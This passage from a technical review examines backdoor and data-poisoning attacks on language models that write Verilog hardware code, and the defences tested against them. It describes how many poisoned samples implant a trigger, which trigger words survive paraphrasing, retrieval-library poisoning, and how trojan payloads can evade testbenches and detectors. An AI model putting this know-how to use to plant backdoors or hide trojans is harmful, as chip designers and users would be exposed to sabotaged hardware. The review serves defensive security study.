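The weakness of this method is that bad code can look malicious. Each poisoned model failed between about 70% and 82% of the VerilogEval problems, and a design that doesn't meet its specification is hard to distinguish from one with a trojan that changes the circuit's function. For every poisoned model, the judge chose that trojan category most often, although the training data contained equal numbers of all four. Such trojans may be easier to learn, or the judge may have counted bugs as trojans. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by running the judge on code from the unpoisoned models, which contains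 many bugs and presumably no trojans.

The judge was also checked in two other ways. A second judge, based on DeepSeek-Coder, gave the same attack success rate of 12% for one model, and a manual inspection agreed with more than 90% of the labels. But both checks used output from a model that the defence had already treated, so they don't validate the 91% to 94% reported for undefended models. The matching 12% rates also don't show that the two judges flagged the same designs.

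*SafeTune* does not explain how its researchers decided that a design contained a trojan, so its rates can't be compared directly with those of the other two studies.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Yang and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. If the share is what matters, a developer can weaken the attack by collecting more clean code.

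Research on general language models suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

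Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the RTL case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the ASR hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also tested prompts with no trigger or with a similar-looking trigger, and the model behaved normally on most of them. The RTL papers lack these controls.

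The principle probably carries over to RTL models, but the figure of 250 does not, because it comes from training a model from scratch to produce gibberish, which is much simpler than adding working logic to a circuit. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. If the principle holds, the roughly 600 examples that gave Yang and colleagues an ASR of 92% would work about as well in a dataset ten times larger, where they would make up only 0.5%. Nobody has published that test for RTL code. Until someone does, developers should not rely on dilution for protection, particularly as RTL datasets are small. The 27,000 pairs in RTLCoder are well within the range that Souly and colleagues covered.

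Even for code, there is probably no universal threshold. A 2026 preprint describes 61 variants of CodeGen-350M, a small code model, fine-tuned with LoRA on Python functions. Some of the triggers were comments, such as a note that the code had passed a security review. With 177 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, three such triggers had an average ASR of 82.8%, compared with the 45.5% that Yang and colleagues got from about 120 examples, though the two studies used different payloads, models and training settings. In the preprint, raising the batch size alone (the number of examples used for each weight update) from 4 to 32 cut the ASR at the 1% rate from 81.7% to 68.3%, but made no difference at 5%.

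In the preprint, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% left the ASR of the comment triggers at about 91% but increased the exposure rate from 2.0% to 16.5%, making the backdoor much less selective. If RTL models behave similarly, the 80% poisoning rate in *RTLGuard* would put trojans into many designs whose prompts contained no trigger.

Even an exposure rate of 2% is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 requests contain the trigger phrase and the ASR is 90%. The model then writes four or five trojans in response to the trigger and about 20 in the other 995 designs. Most of the trojans would appear where the attacker did not intend them, and each gives somebody another chance to discover the backdoor.

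Triggers that change the code itself, such as a renamed variable, did much worse in the same experiments. At a poisoning rate of 5%, they had an ASR of 31% and an exposure rate of 17.5%, for a score of 1.14 by the formula above, compared with 1.89 for comments. Most models trained on one kind of code change also reacted to kinds they had not been trained on, so they seem to have learned to respond to odd-looking code in general.

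This makes naming and formatting conventions harder to use as triggers, though perhaps only for attackers who can't control the training. Tran and colleagues used the formatting style of a programmer's existing code as the trigger. Off-the-shelf models did not recognise such styles, so they first trained their models to imitate them and only then taught them to write vulnerable code in one style. For one class of vulnerability, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote vulnerable code in 95% of cases when the existing code was in the trigger style. Its scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than 5%. Only a malicious supplier could arrange both the particular order of training and the roughly 13,600 to 32,700 training samples that the method used for each vulnerability.

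### Attacks on related tools

Few other attacks on hardware models have appeared. A May 2026 survey by Knechtel and colleagues describes only *RTL-Breaker* in its passage on backdoors. The closest related work may be *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which attacks models that write programs for industrial controllers.

High-level synthesis is an obvious next target. Its tools translate programs in a language such as C into RTL, and language models can now write the input programs. *SAGE-HLS* (2025), for example, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,700 such programs. An attacker could poison this kind of dataset in the same way as a Verilog one, but the payload would also have to remain after the translation. Synthesis tools tend to remove logic that affects no output, which could eliminate a payload like the one Yang and colleagues used. An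 attacker can also tamper with the synthesis tool itself instead of the language model, as Pilato, Basu and colleagues showed in *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis*.

An attacker can also use retrieval to make a model write vulnerable code, without training the model. Some systems search a library of existing code for examples relevant to the request and put them into the model's prompt. *VeriRAG* does this for Verilog with a curated RTL dataset. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) attacked such systems for Java and C. They took a library of 12,053 clean code samples and added 85 vulnerable ones, each written for a task they expected a programmer to request. All 85 appeared among the top three search results for their task, and the three models tested reproduced the chosen vulnerability in 80% to 93% of cases.

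An attack on the library needs no trigger phrase, because an ordinary request for the right kind of code retrieves the poisoned sample. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) presents tampering with the search component as stealthier, because poisoning a library usually takes many samples. Gadey and colleagues needed only one sample per task, which weakens that argument. Neither study involved hardware code. *VeriRAG* automatically checks the syntax and function of the code it generates, so a poisoned Verilog sample would also need a payload that those checks do not activate.

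## Whether tests and reviews notice the trojan

For a backdoored RTL model to escape notice, the model must look normal to whoever evaluates it, and its malicious designs must look normal to the engineers who check them. Papers on these attacks often treat evidence about the model as evidence about the designs.

### Normal-looking models and normal-looking designs

Mankali and colleagues' nearly unchanged pass@1 scores do not support their conclusion that VerilogEval could not detect their payloads. The benchmark's ordinary prompts lack the trigger phrase, so it never tested the payloads. The scores would have looked the same if the payload had been a circuit that always outputs zero, which almost any test would catch. They are evidence that the model looks normal without the trigger, but they do not show whether tests would catch the sabotaged circuits.

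The same applies to *SafeTune*, in which Rezakhani and colleagues write that VerilogEval and two similar benchmarks, RTLLM and CVDP, are insufficient for finding such backdoors. Their poisoned Qwen model and a version trained on filtered data had identical pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 scores, which is surprising for two separately trained models. The comparison also adds little because the filter had hardly weakened the backdoor.

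Mankali and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include rare words and phrases. This would help if a tester happened to include the trigger word and ask for the kind of circuit the backdoor targets. Someone would still have to read the generated code, because some payloads pass functional tests.

Yang and colleagues put the triggers into the benchmark prompts, so their scores reflect how the malicious designs performed. With the "security" trigger, the backdoored Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the payload into 146 of 156 designs, and 72 of the 156 passed their testbenches. Only 10 designs lacked the payload, so at least 62 of those that passed contained it. The cleanly trained version solved 65 problems on ordinary prompts. The backdoored CodeLlama-7B scored the same as its clean version, and the backdoored DeepSeek-Coder-7B scored 2.6 points lower than its clean version.

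This shows only that trojaned designs can pass the tests when the payload cannot change any output. A design whose payload produces wrong outputs might fail the same tests, depending on how often the payload's activation condition occurs in them.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a trojan activates when a signal that is b bits wide has one particular value. If a testbench applies n random values, the chance that it hits the activation condition at least once is

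P = 1 − (1 − 1/2ᵇ)ⁿ

When n is much smaller than 2ᵇ, this is roughly n/2ᵇ.

| Activation condition | Possible values | Tests | Chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit value | 16 | All 16 values | 100% |
| One 8-bit value | 256 | 1,000 random values | 98% |
| Two particular bytes in a row | 65,536 | 1,000 random bytes | 1.5% |
| One 32-bit value | 4.3 billion | 1 million random values | 0.02% |

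The two-byte condition comes from a trojan described in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026). The trojan stores the previous byte, compares it and the current byte with two constants, and forces a reset if both match.

Each extra bit in the trigger condition roughly halves the chance that a random test value matches it. For a 32-bit condition, a tester needs about 3 billion random values to have an even chance of a match. A simulator that processed 10,000 values per second would need three and a half days, or about 40 million years for a 64-bit condition. The wider condition needs only a slightly larger comparator in hardware.

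However, a rare condition makes the trojan harder for the attacker to activate. Somebody has to supply the right value to the finished chip or wait for it to occur by chance, so a 32-bit condition is of little use to an attacker who can't send data to the device.

All the payloads in *RTL-Breaker* belong in the table's first two rows except the slower adder, which has no activation condition. Sixteen inputs cover every request pattern of the arbiter and every input of the priority encoder. An ordinary memory test writes to each address and reads it back. Here that takes 256 writes and 256 reads, and it is certain to expose the constant at the top address. Engineers also tend to deliberately test extreme values such as the highest address.

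A testbench can meet the trojan's condition and still not detect the fault. The sabotaged arbiter gives access to requester 2 whenever requesters 0, 2 and 3 compete, which is correct if it is requester 2's turn. A test that tries each request pattern once may therefore miss the fault, but holding these three requests for several cycles will expose it. The FIFO payload skips a write, so the error appears only when the testbench later reads that slot and compares the result with what it wrote.

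The formula also assumes random inputs, but real workloads are not random. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) gave a processor a trojan that counts certain common instructions, such as branches. Once the count passes 100, the trojan replaces every incoming instruction with one that halts the program. A test that runs a few dozen instructions after each reset would never trigger it, but almost any real program would do so quickly.

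### What the rest of the design flow can catch

Mankali and colleagues did not study how well designers defend against trojans, and they concede that the usual design flow "might offer some inherent and basic defense capabilities". They write that attackers would therefore need payloads that activate only under rare conditions, which testing and verification are unlikely to cover. This is plausible, but their warning about inadequate detection then depends largely on payloads they did not build.

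Knechtel and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on *RTL-Breaker*, explain the danger differently in their survey. They write that the modifications can evade standard functional checks because the syntax remains valid. But valid syntax only lets a design compile and doesn't help a wrong output pass a simulation.

The table below shows whether the common checks would notice the published payloads. None of the papers ran this comparison, so the entries are inferred from how each check works.

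| Check | Arbiter, FIFO and memory | Slower adder | Yang and colleagues' extra signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes, if the tests hit the condition and check the result | No | No |
| Coverage report | Yes, as code that the tests never ran | No | No |
| Equivalence with a trusted reference | Yes | No | No |
| Formal properties | Yes, if someone writes the right property | No | Not with properties about outputs |
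| Synthesis and timing reports | Unlikely | Yes, if the delay matters | Possibly |
| Human review | Likely in a small module | Likely, if the reviewer expects a fast adder | Likely, if the reviewer asks what the signal is for |

**Coverage** is a record of which parts of the code the tests have run. In the sabotaged FIFO, the payload has its own branch, which runs only for one byte value. If the tests never supply that value, the coverage report lists the branch as unexecuted. The same would be true of a branch with a 32-bit condition, so a coverage report can point to a trojan that a million random tests would almost certainly not trigger. But large designs contain plenty of other code that tests don't reach, such as handling for errors that should never happen, so a reviewer has to ask why each unexecuted piece is there instead of assuming it is harmless.

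Equivalence checking compares two designs by mathematical proof instead of testing sample inputs. The tool either proves that the designs give the same outputs for all inputs or finds an input for which they differ. A rare trigger does not hide a trojan from a completed check, but the proof can become impractical for large or very different designs.

Design teams routinely run equivalence checks between the RTL code and the netlist to confirm that synthesis has not changed the design. If a backdoored model wrote the RTL code, the trojan is in both versions and the check passes. To catch it, the team needs an independent description of the intended behaviour, which it may not have if it asked a language model for the module. It could ask an unrelated model for a second version and compare the two, but many of the differences would be ordinary mistakes, given that the unpoisoned models in Yang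 and colleagues' study solved fewer than half of the VerilogEval problems.

Formal property checking needs no complete reference. An engineer writes a rule that the design must always obey, and the tool tries to prove it or find a counterexample. The rule for the arbiter could be that a requester that keeps asking for access gets it within four turns, and the rule for the FIFO that every item comes out as it went in. These are natural rules for such circuits, so an engineer could write them without suspecting a trojan. But the method finds only behaviour that breaks a written rule, so a rule about fairness won't reveal a leak.

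The slower adder passes all these functional checks because it computes the same sums as a correct, faster design. Mankali and colleagues are right that syntax and functionality checks are not enough to catch it.

But chip designers also check timing. After synthesis, a timing tool adds up the delays along each path through the circuit and reports any path too slow for the intended clock speed. A ripple-carry adder's delay grows in proportion to its width, so a 64-bit version could well fail this check, but a 4-bit version probably would not. If the slow adder causes a violation, the report identifies it. If it doesn't, the chip still runs at its planned speed and the attacker has achieved little. The attack does real damage mainly when a team accepts a lower clock speed without asking why the adder is slow.

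Synthesis reports also list how many gates and registers each module uses. A comparison with one constant adds a few gates, which nobody would notice in a large design. In a module as small as those in the benchmark tasks, they might stand out, but only to someone who knew roughly how big the module should be.

These checks work only as well as engineers apply them, and survey data suggest that ordinary verification misses many bugs. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 604 participants, who spend roughly half of their project time on verification. Only 5% of those working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, where the first manufactured version is good enough for production. Siemens EDA's figure for 2024 was 14.4%. For reprogrammable chips, Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that 87% of projects in the 2024 survey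 had at least one non-trivial bug that escaped into production. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that only 35% of designs in an earlier edition used formal property checking.

If accidental bugs get through, a deliberately hidden one could too, but we can't estimate from the survey how often. Its respondents work on entire chips, many of them processors and AI accelerators. Those chips can fail because of firmware, power or timing as well as logic. A language model typically writes one small RTL module, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a whole chip. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has an interest in the finding that verification is falling behind.

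### The payload that changes no output

Yang and colleagues call their payload, the unused copy of the module's input, "functionally transparent". The code includes an attribute to keep the synthesis tool from deleting the signal, as it normally would. They describe the signal as a covert register that leaks the input through a side channel.

The code declares the variable with the Verilog keyword "reg", but as written it is not a hardware register. Such a variable becomes a storage element only if the surrounding code makes it hold its value, usually between clock edges. This code updates it whenever the input changes, so synthesis should turn it into combinational logic, in effect a second wire carrying the input. Because it stores nothing, an attacker who later gained access to the chip could not use it to read an earlier input.

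The wire also drives nothing, so the data could leak only through a physical side effect such as power consumption. This is possible in principle because a wire uses a little energy each time it switches. But the original input wires already switch with the same data, so the payload matters only if the copy makes the data noticeably easier to recover.

Yang and colleagues do not show that the payload leaks information. They report no power measurements or simulations and no attempt to recover an input. They acknowledge as a limitation that testbenches do not capture security properties after synthesis, including leakage through preserved registers. To demonstrate a leak, they would have to synthesise the same module with and without the payload and show that an attacker learns more from the version with the payload.

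This doesn't undermine the measurements of the backdoor itself, because the models did learn to add a specific piece of code when the trigger phrase was present, and the attack success rate (ASR) correctly measures how often they did. But a payload that does nothing can easily pass every functional test. An attacker needs a payload that is both harmful and hard to detect, and this one has not been shown to be harmful.

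The trojan may also be easier to find than Yang and colleagues suggest when they argue that a two-line trojan is difficult to spot in a code review. Code style checkers commonly warn about signals that nothing reads, and a text search will list every signal with a keep attribute. Engineers also use these attributes legitimately, for instance to observe a signal while debugging, so a reviewer would have to ask about each one, but that is not much work in a module of 30 lines.

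For safety-critical hardware, they recommend adding formal verification and trojan detection after synthesis. Formal verification of the outputs would miss their own payload, so of the two, only trojan detection could catch it.

### Automatic trojan detectors

Trojan detectors look for signs of malicious logic in a design and don't need a trusted reference to compare it with. The studies below tested them on trojans that people or general language models inserted into existing designs, not on the output of a backdoored RTL model.

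In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector from language models already specialised for RTL. The language model reads a module and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each piece of text. The detector averages these vectors, compresses the result to 128 numbers and passes it to a classifier based on decision trees. For training and testing, the researchers collected about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 write four trojaned versions of each, one for each type of effect (function, leakage, denial of service and performance). They removed comments about the trojans and replaced variable names that would have revealed them.

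They report F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of trojans found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They compared their detector with GPT-4o, which they asked whether each module contained a trojan, and with two graph neural networks, GNN4TJ and TrojanSAINT. A graph neural network represents a circuit as connected signals or gates and learns which patterns of connections indicate a trojan. Rezakhani and colleagues use one to filter training data.

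| Detector | F1 for trojaned modules | F1 for clean modules |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every module trojaned | 0.89 | 0 |
| GNN4TJ | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| *TrojanLoC* | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.96 |

The first row is a calculation, not a reported result. About 80% of the modules were trojaned, so a detector that flagged every module would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. TrojanSAINT's F1 of 0.88 is therefore less impressive than it looks. GNN4TJ classified only 27% of the modules correctly, and reversing all its answers would have raised that to 73%. A result so far below chance suggests that the method was badly matched to these designs, so it is a poor basis for dismissing graph methods in general. GNN4TJ also failed to process 14% of the designs, and 21% could not be synthesised for TrojanSAINT.

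The high share of trojans in the test set also makes *TrojanLoC* look more practical than it would be in a design house. One version has a precision and recall of 0.99. Among 1,000 test modules, 800 of them trojaned, it would find 792 trojans and raise about 8 false alarms, which is 4% of the 200 clean modules. If only 1 module in 1,000 were trojaned, then at the same rates it would find nearly all of the 10 trojans in 10,000 modules but also flag about 400 clean ones, so roughly one alarm in 40 would be real. The detector could still be useful, since reviewing 410 modules is much less work than reviewing 10,000.

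Another problem is that the clean training designs came from public code and textbooks, while GPT-4.1 had rewritten every trojaned one. A detector could partly learn to recognise GPT-4.1's way of writing Verilog. This matters especially for backdoored RTL models, because the same model writes both the clean and the malicious designs. The researchers could have tested for this by having GPT-4.1 make harmless changes to the clean designs as well.

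*TrojanLoC* can also mark individual suspicious lines, with an F1 of 0.89 for trojan lines and 0.96 for clean ones. Unless the researchers rebalanced the test set, these scores imply that trojan lines made up between about a fifth and a third of all lines, or roughly 30 to 45 lines per trojaned module. The payload in Yang and colleagues' study has two lines, and those in *RTL-Breaker* have only a few, so they would probably be harder to find.

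Xiao and colleagues write that true trojan lines consistently appear in the top 3% to 5% of the detector's ranking. If a fifth or more of the lines are malicious, most of them cannot fit into the top 5%. The claim can only mean that some of each trojan's lines rank that high, which would be enough to show a reviewer where to look.

GPT-4o's result may be more useful to a small design team. Without special training, GPT-4o found 94% of the trojans with a precision of 0.99. A team could ask an unrelated general model to review whatever its RTL model writes, at little cost. The trojans may have been easy to find, since the researchers had instructed GPT-4.1 to make them follow clear malicious patterns. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

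For graph neural networks, Thorat and colleagues report much better results than Xiao and colleagues did, with a precision of 98.66% and a recall of 92.30%. But they had only 51 designs, and their test set contained 9 trojaned designs and 2 clean ones. A single run on 9 trojans can give a recall of 88.9% or 100% but nothing in between, so the 92.30% must be an average or come from other data. Two clean designs are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since a detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean designs would still get both right a quarter of the time.

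Trojans can still be detected after synthesis, which turns the code into a netlist of logic gates. In a 2025 contest organised by the design-software company Cadence, teams had to find ten known types of RTL trojan in netlists without a trusted reference. Using data from the contest, Nader Tehrani and colleagues found that each of the ten trojans leaves a recognisable structure, such as a chain of registers or a group of comparators that all feed one gate. They wrote nine search rules for these structures, with one rule covering two similar trojans.

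On the contest's 60 hidden netlists, the rules identified the malicious gates with an average F1 of 0.957, compared with 0.886 for the top five teams. They correctly classified 19 of the 20 clean netlists (95%), compared with 70% for the top teams. The rules processed the whole set in less than a minute. A language model that the researchers trained for comparison scored an F1 of 0.254, partly because the contest supplied only 30 labelled netlists.

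These results suggest that a trojan can still be found after synthesis. But the method checks for only nine known patterns, and the researchers wrote its rules from the source code of the trojans they were looking for. A payload with a different structure, including the extra signal in Yang and colleagues' study, would need its own rule. Learned detectors are less rigid, but Knechtel and colleagues' survey indicates that detection rates fall when attackers adapt their trojans to the detector.

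## Experiments on filtering data, rewriting prompts and changing decoding

Trojan detectors examine a design after the model has written it. A defender can also act earlier, by cleaning the training data so that the model never learns the backdoor, or by stopping the trigger phrase from influencing the output. Rezakhani and colleagues tried both in *SafeTune*. Yang and colleagues worked only on the trigger phrase, because a company that downloads a finished model usually cannot clean its training data. Filtering the data achieved very little, but some methods that act on the prompt worked well.

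### How SafeTune cleans a dataset

SafeTune treats the two halves of each training pair separately. For the prompt, it computes a risk score. An embedding model called GTE-large converts the prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then estimates a risk between 0 and 1. Rezakhani and colleagues trained 100 trees to minimise

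Σ (rᵢ − f(z(pᵢ)))²

where z(pᵢ) is the list of numbers for prompt pᵢ, f is the tree model, and rᵢ is the risk it should predict.

Simple rules set the values of rᵢ by checking for trojan-related terms, suspicious numeric conditions and trigger-like phrasing, without using knowledge of which prompts were poisoned. The score therefore measures how closely a prompt resembles wording that the researchers already considered suspicious. The embedding may help detect paraphrases of that wording, but there is no reason for an innocent word like "robust" to be flagged unless the rules covered it.

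SafeTune rewrites the prompt of a high-scoring sample instead of removing the sample. A 120-billion-parameter open model writes five versions of the prompt, and SafeTune keeps the one with the lowest score.

SafeTune rejects samples based only on their code. It converts the Verilog into a data-flow graph, whose nodes are signals and operations and whose connections show which values feed into which. A graph neural network then updates each node's description twice, each time combining it with those of its neighbours, so the final description covers the circuit within two steps of the node. The network uses all the nodes to estimate the probability that the design contains a trojan, and SafeTune discards the sample if this probability exceeds a threshold, whose value the researchers don't give. The method needs no trusted reference design or simulation, but a small trojan adds few nodes to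 the graph of a large circuit such as an encryption core.

SafeTune also has a step for when the model is in use. A paraphrasing agent rewrites each incoming prompt before the model sees it, with the aim of keeping the requested function but losing the trigger. For the experiment, ChatGPT-5.1 rewrote the 125 test prompts to remove or alter terms that might act as triggers. The two steps had very different effects on the attack success rate (ASR):

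| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtered training data | 91% | 94% |
| Paraphrased test prompts | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

The rates for individual designs don't quite match these totals. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the five designs had 25 test prompts. If so, the Qwen model wrote trojans for 51 of the 125 paraphrased prompts, or 41% instead of 37%.

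Rezakhani and colleagues conclude that filtering and paraphrasing complement each other. Adding the filter to paraphrasing cut the number of trojans from 51 to 41 for Qwen and from 52 to 46 for CodeLlama. But the whole net reduction across the two models came from the memory (SRAM) designs, where each model wrote eight fewer trojans. On the other four designs together, Qwen wrote two fewer with the filter and CodeLlama wrote two more.

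### Why the filter did so little

Without paraphrasing, the filter reduced the number of trojans from 118 to 113 for Qwen and from 119 to 118 for CodeLlama. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. The result is surprising because the test favoured the filter. The researchers trained the graph classifier on samples from the same collection as the fine-tuning data, in which all the trojans were variants of 70 originals. A real attacker could use trojans that the classifier was not trained on.

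The filter may have missed too many poisoned samples. Rezakhani and colleagues don't report what share of the trojans it caught, how many clean designs it rejected, or how many of the 1,000 fine-tuning samples were poisoned. Suppose that 500 were poisoned and that the filter caught 80% of them without rejecting any clean designs. The remaining dataset would have 600 samples, 100 of them poisoned, for a poisoning rate of 17%. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a rate of 5% was enough for an ASR of 92%.

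A filter that misses some poisoned examples looks even worse if their number matters more than their share of the training data, as Souly and colleagues found for general language models. Removing most of them would then help only if too few remained for the model to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues call for defences that still work when an attacker needs only a constant number of poisoned samples.

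The filter may also have removed almost nothing. The Qwen models trained with and without it had identical benchmark scores, and the paper says the fine-tuning set had 1,000 samples but also refers to 1,000 sanitised samples. The paper does not report how many samples the filter rejected, which would have settled this.

Rewriting the training prompts could have made matters worse. If a trojaned design gets past the graph classifier, SafeTune keeps it and pairs it with a safer-looking prompt. Training on that sample then teaches the model to write a trojan for an ordinary request. This could weaken the link between the trigger phrase and the trojan while leaving the model just as likely to write trojans. Only a test on prompts without the trigger would reveal the problem.

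The test prompts themselves may also have asked for trojan-like behaviour. If so, even a perfect filter could not lower the ASR that came from those prompts, but paraphrasing could, because ChatGPT-5.1 was told to remove suspicious terms. This would explain why the table shows almost no effect from filtering and a large one from paraphrasing.

Running the same 125 prompts through an unpoisoned model would have tested this explanation, but *SafeTune* does not include this control. An ASR close to 90% from that model would mean there was little for the filter to fix, and an ASR close to zero would mean the filter had failed. *RTLGuard* lacks this control too.

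The same uncertainty affects the result for paraphrasing, which accounted for most of SafeTune's effect. A rewritten prompt that drops part of the specification may yield fewer trojans but also the wrong circuit. The paper's benchmark scores compare models trained on raw and filtered data, so they don't show how paraphrasing affected the quality of the designs.

### Removing or rewording the trigger

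Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner test of prompt rewriting because their payload is a fixed piece of code that no benchmark problem asks for. Rewriting a prompt therefore cannot remove the payload by removing a request for it. They tried three existing methods on their three triggers ("cf", the extra sentence and "security").

ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues designed for ordinary text, removes words that don't fit their context. It relies on perplexity, a number that is high when a language model predicts a text badly. As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes it, the suspicion score of the i-th word is

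fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. A high score means that the text reads more naturally once the word is gone. Yang and colleagues computed the scores with GPT-2 and deleted either the most suspicious token (a word or part of a word) or the five most suspicious.

For back-translation, they had GPT-5 translate the prompt into Chinese and back into English. For paraphrasing, they told GPT-5 to assume that the prompt was unsafe and to rewrite it as a safe one. The table gives the resulting ASRs, averaged over the three models:

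| Defence | VerilogEval, all triggers | VerilogEval, "security" | ResBench, all triggers | ResBench, "security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| ONION, one token | 81% | 86% | 56% | 16% |
| ONION, five tokens | 60% | 79% | 12% | 0% |
| Back-translation | 69% | 86% | 48% | 38% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 49% | 13% | 36% |

ONION worked much better on ResBench, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its shorter prompts. A trigger makes up more of a short prompt, so removing it changes the perplexity more. VerilogEval prompts are longer and contain more technical terms and numbers that GPT-2 may score as unlikely. Real specifications are often longer still. Deleting a single token also had little effect on the "cf" trigger, because the attack inserts "cf" three times.

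The "security" results on ResBench suggest that ONION, when it succeeds, does so by deleting the trigger. With one deleted token, all three models had an ASR of exactly 16.07%, or 9 of 56 prompts. ONION uses only the prompt to choose what to delete, so it deletes the same tokens for every model. The simplest explanation is that it removed "security" from 47 prompts and that every model wrote the payload for the other nine. With five deletions, no model wrote the payload. These results also strengthen the evidence that the backdoor depends on its trigger.

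But ONION also deletes useful words. GPT-2 may assign a low probability to a bit width or a reset condition that is essential to the prompt. With five deletions, average pass@1 on VerilogEval was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than a clean model's on ordinary prompts.

Because the trigger word "security" carries meaning, a good translator has to preserve it, and a paraphraser is likely to replace it with a synonym such as "secure" or "safe". Yang and colleagues found that the attack's success then depends on whether the synonym also triggers the backdoor. On ResBench, the attack success rate after paraphrasing was 14% for CodeLlama but 61% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The instruction to produce a "safe" prompt may have made paraphrasing less effective by encouraging GPT-5 to keep or add such words.

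Paraphrasing removed meaningless triggers much more easily than natural words. Against "cf" and the extra sentence, it reduced the ASR to between 5% and 20% on VerilogEval and to under 4% on ResBench. Without a defence, an attacker lost almost no reliability by choosing a natural word, which was much more likely to survive paraphrasing.

### Semantic Consensus Decoding

Yang and colleagues propose Semantic Consensus Decoding, which looks for the functional requirements in a specification instead of the trigger. These are the parts that determine what the circuit does, such as bit widths, timing, reset behaviour, and inputs and outputs. The method treats everything else as potentially unsafe. Requests for clean, efficient or secure code count as non-functional because they would not change the testbench.

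A language model with 0.6 billion parameters extracts the functional requirements. Given the request "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean", it should return "8-bit synchronous counter". Two professional Verilog engineers annotated 100 specifications by hand for its training data. GPT-4o then annotated the rest of the dataset, using the three most similar hand-annotated examples as a guide for each specification. GPT-5 screened the results, which left 9,600 examples.

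Yang and colleagues also had two engineers check the extractor on 100 benchmark specifications. In 80 cases it kept all the functional requirements and removed everything else. In 17 it made minor mistakes, and in 3 it lost information the model needed to write the code. It is sometimes unclear what counts as a requirement, since a request for an "efficient implementation" may reflect a real limit on size or speed.

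They call the extractor trigger-agnostic, meaning it was not trained to detect particular triggers. But its design rules require it to remove security adjectives, and the published examples of correct extraction contain all three triggers from the experiments. If such wording was common in the training data, the test was easier than an attack with an unfamiliar phrase.

The code model doesn't simply receive the shortened specification. At each step of writing, it computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. The defence runs the model twice at each step, once with the full specification and once with the extracted requirements. Both runs also include the code written so far. It then combines the two sets of logits:

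fused = key + w · (full − key)

Here "full" stands for the logits from the full specification and "key" for those from the extracted requirements. The weight w depends on how far the two sets diverge:

D = √[ (1/V) · Σ (fullᵢ − keyᵢ)² ]

w = e^(−βD)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and β sets the strength of the defence and is 1.5 by default. If the two sets of logits are the same, D is 0, w is 1, and the model writes what it would have written without the defence. If D is 2, w is about 0.05 and the extracted requirements almost entirely determine the next token.

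The reasoning is that a phrase like "clean code" should barely change the logits, whereas a trigger phrase should change them a lot where the payload begins. The defence then ignores the phrase at that point. Because both runs are conditioned on the code written so far, the defence has to stop the payload at its first tokens. Once those have been generated, even the run without the trigger may complete the payload.

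The extraction takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per request. With optimised software, Yang and colleagues generated 512 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model in about 1.5 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The defence needs no training data or retraining, but it needs every logit at every step. A design house that runs an open RTL model on its own machines has access to the logits, but a customer of a commercial service usually does not.

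### How well the decoding defence works

Yang and colleagues report an average ASR of 2.16% on VerilogEval and 1.39% on ResBench with this defence. The ResBench average seems to mix two settings. Its CodeLlama figures of 3.57%, 0% and 0% match the results listed elsewhere in the paper for β = 2.5, not those for the stated default of β = 1.5, which are 10.71%, 0% and 3.57%. Using the default figures raises the average to about 2.6%. That is still far below the 11.9% of ONION, the next best defence on ResBench, but the lead is slightly less than the ten points the paper claims.

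The defence also kept the ASR low at higher poisoning rates. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on VerilogEval, the defended ASR was 1.5% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 4.7% at a rate of 10%. It was between about 3% and 4% for the smallest and largest Qwen models, which have 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

The pass@1 scores suggest that the defence does little harm to the code:

| Model and benchmark | Clean model, ordinary prompts | Backdoored model, no defence | Backdoored model, defended |
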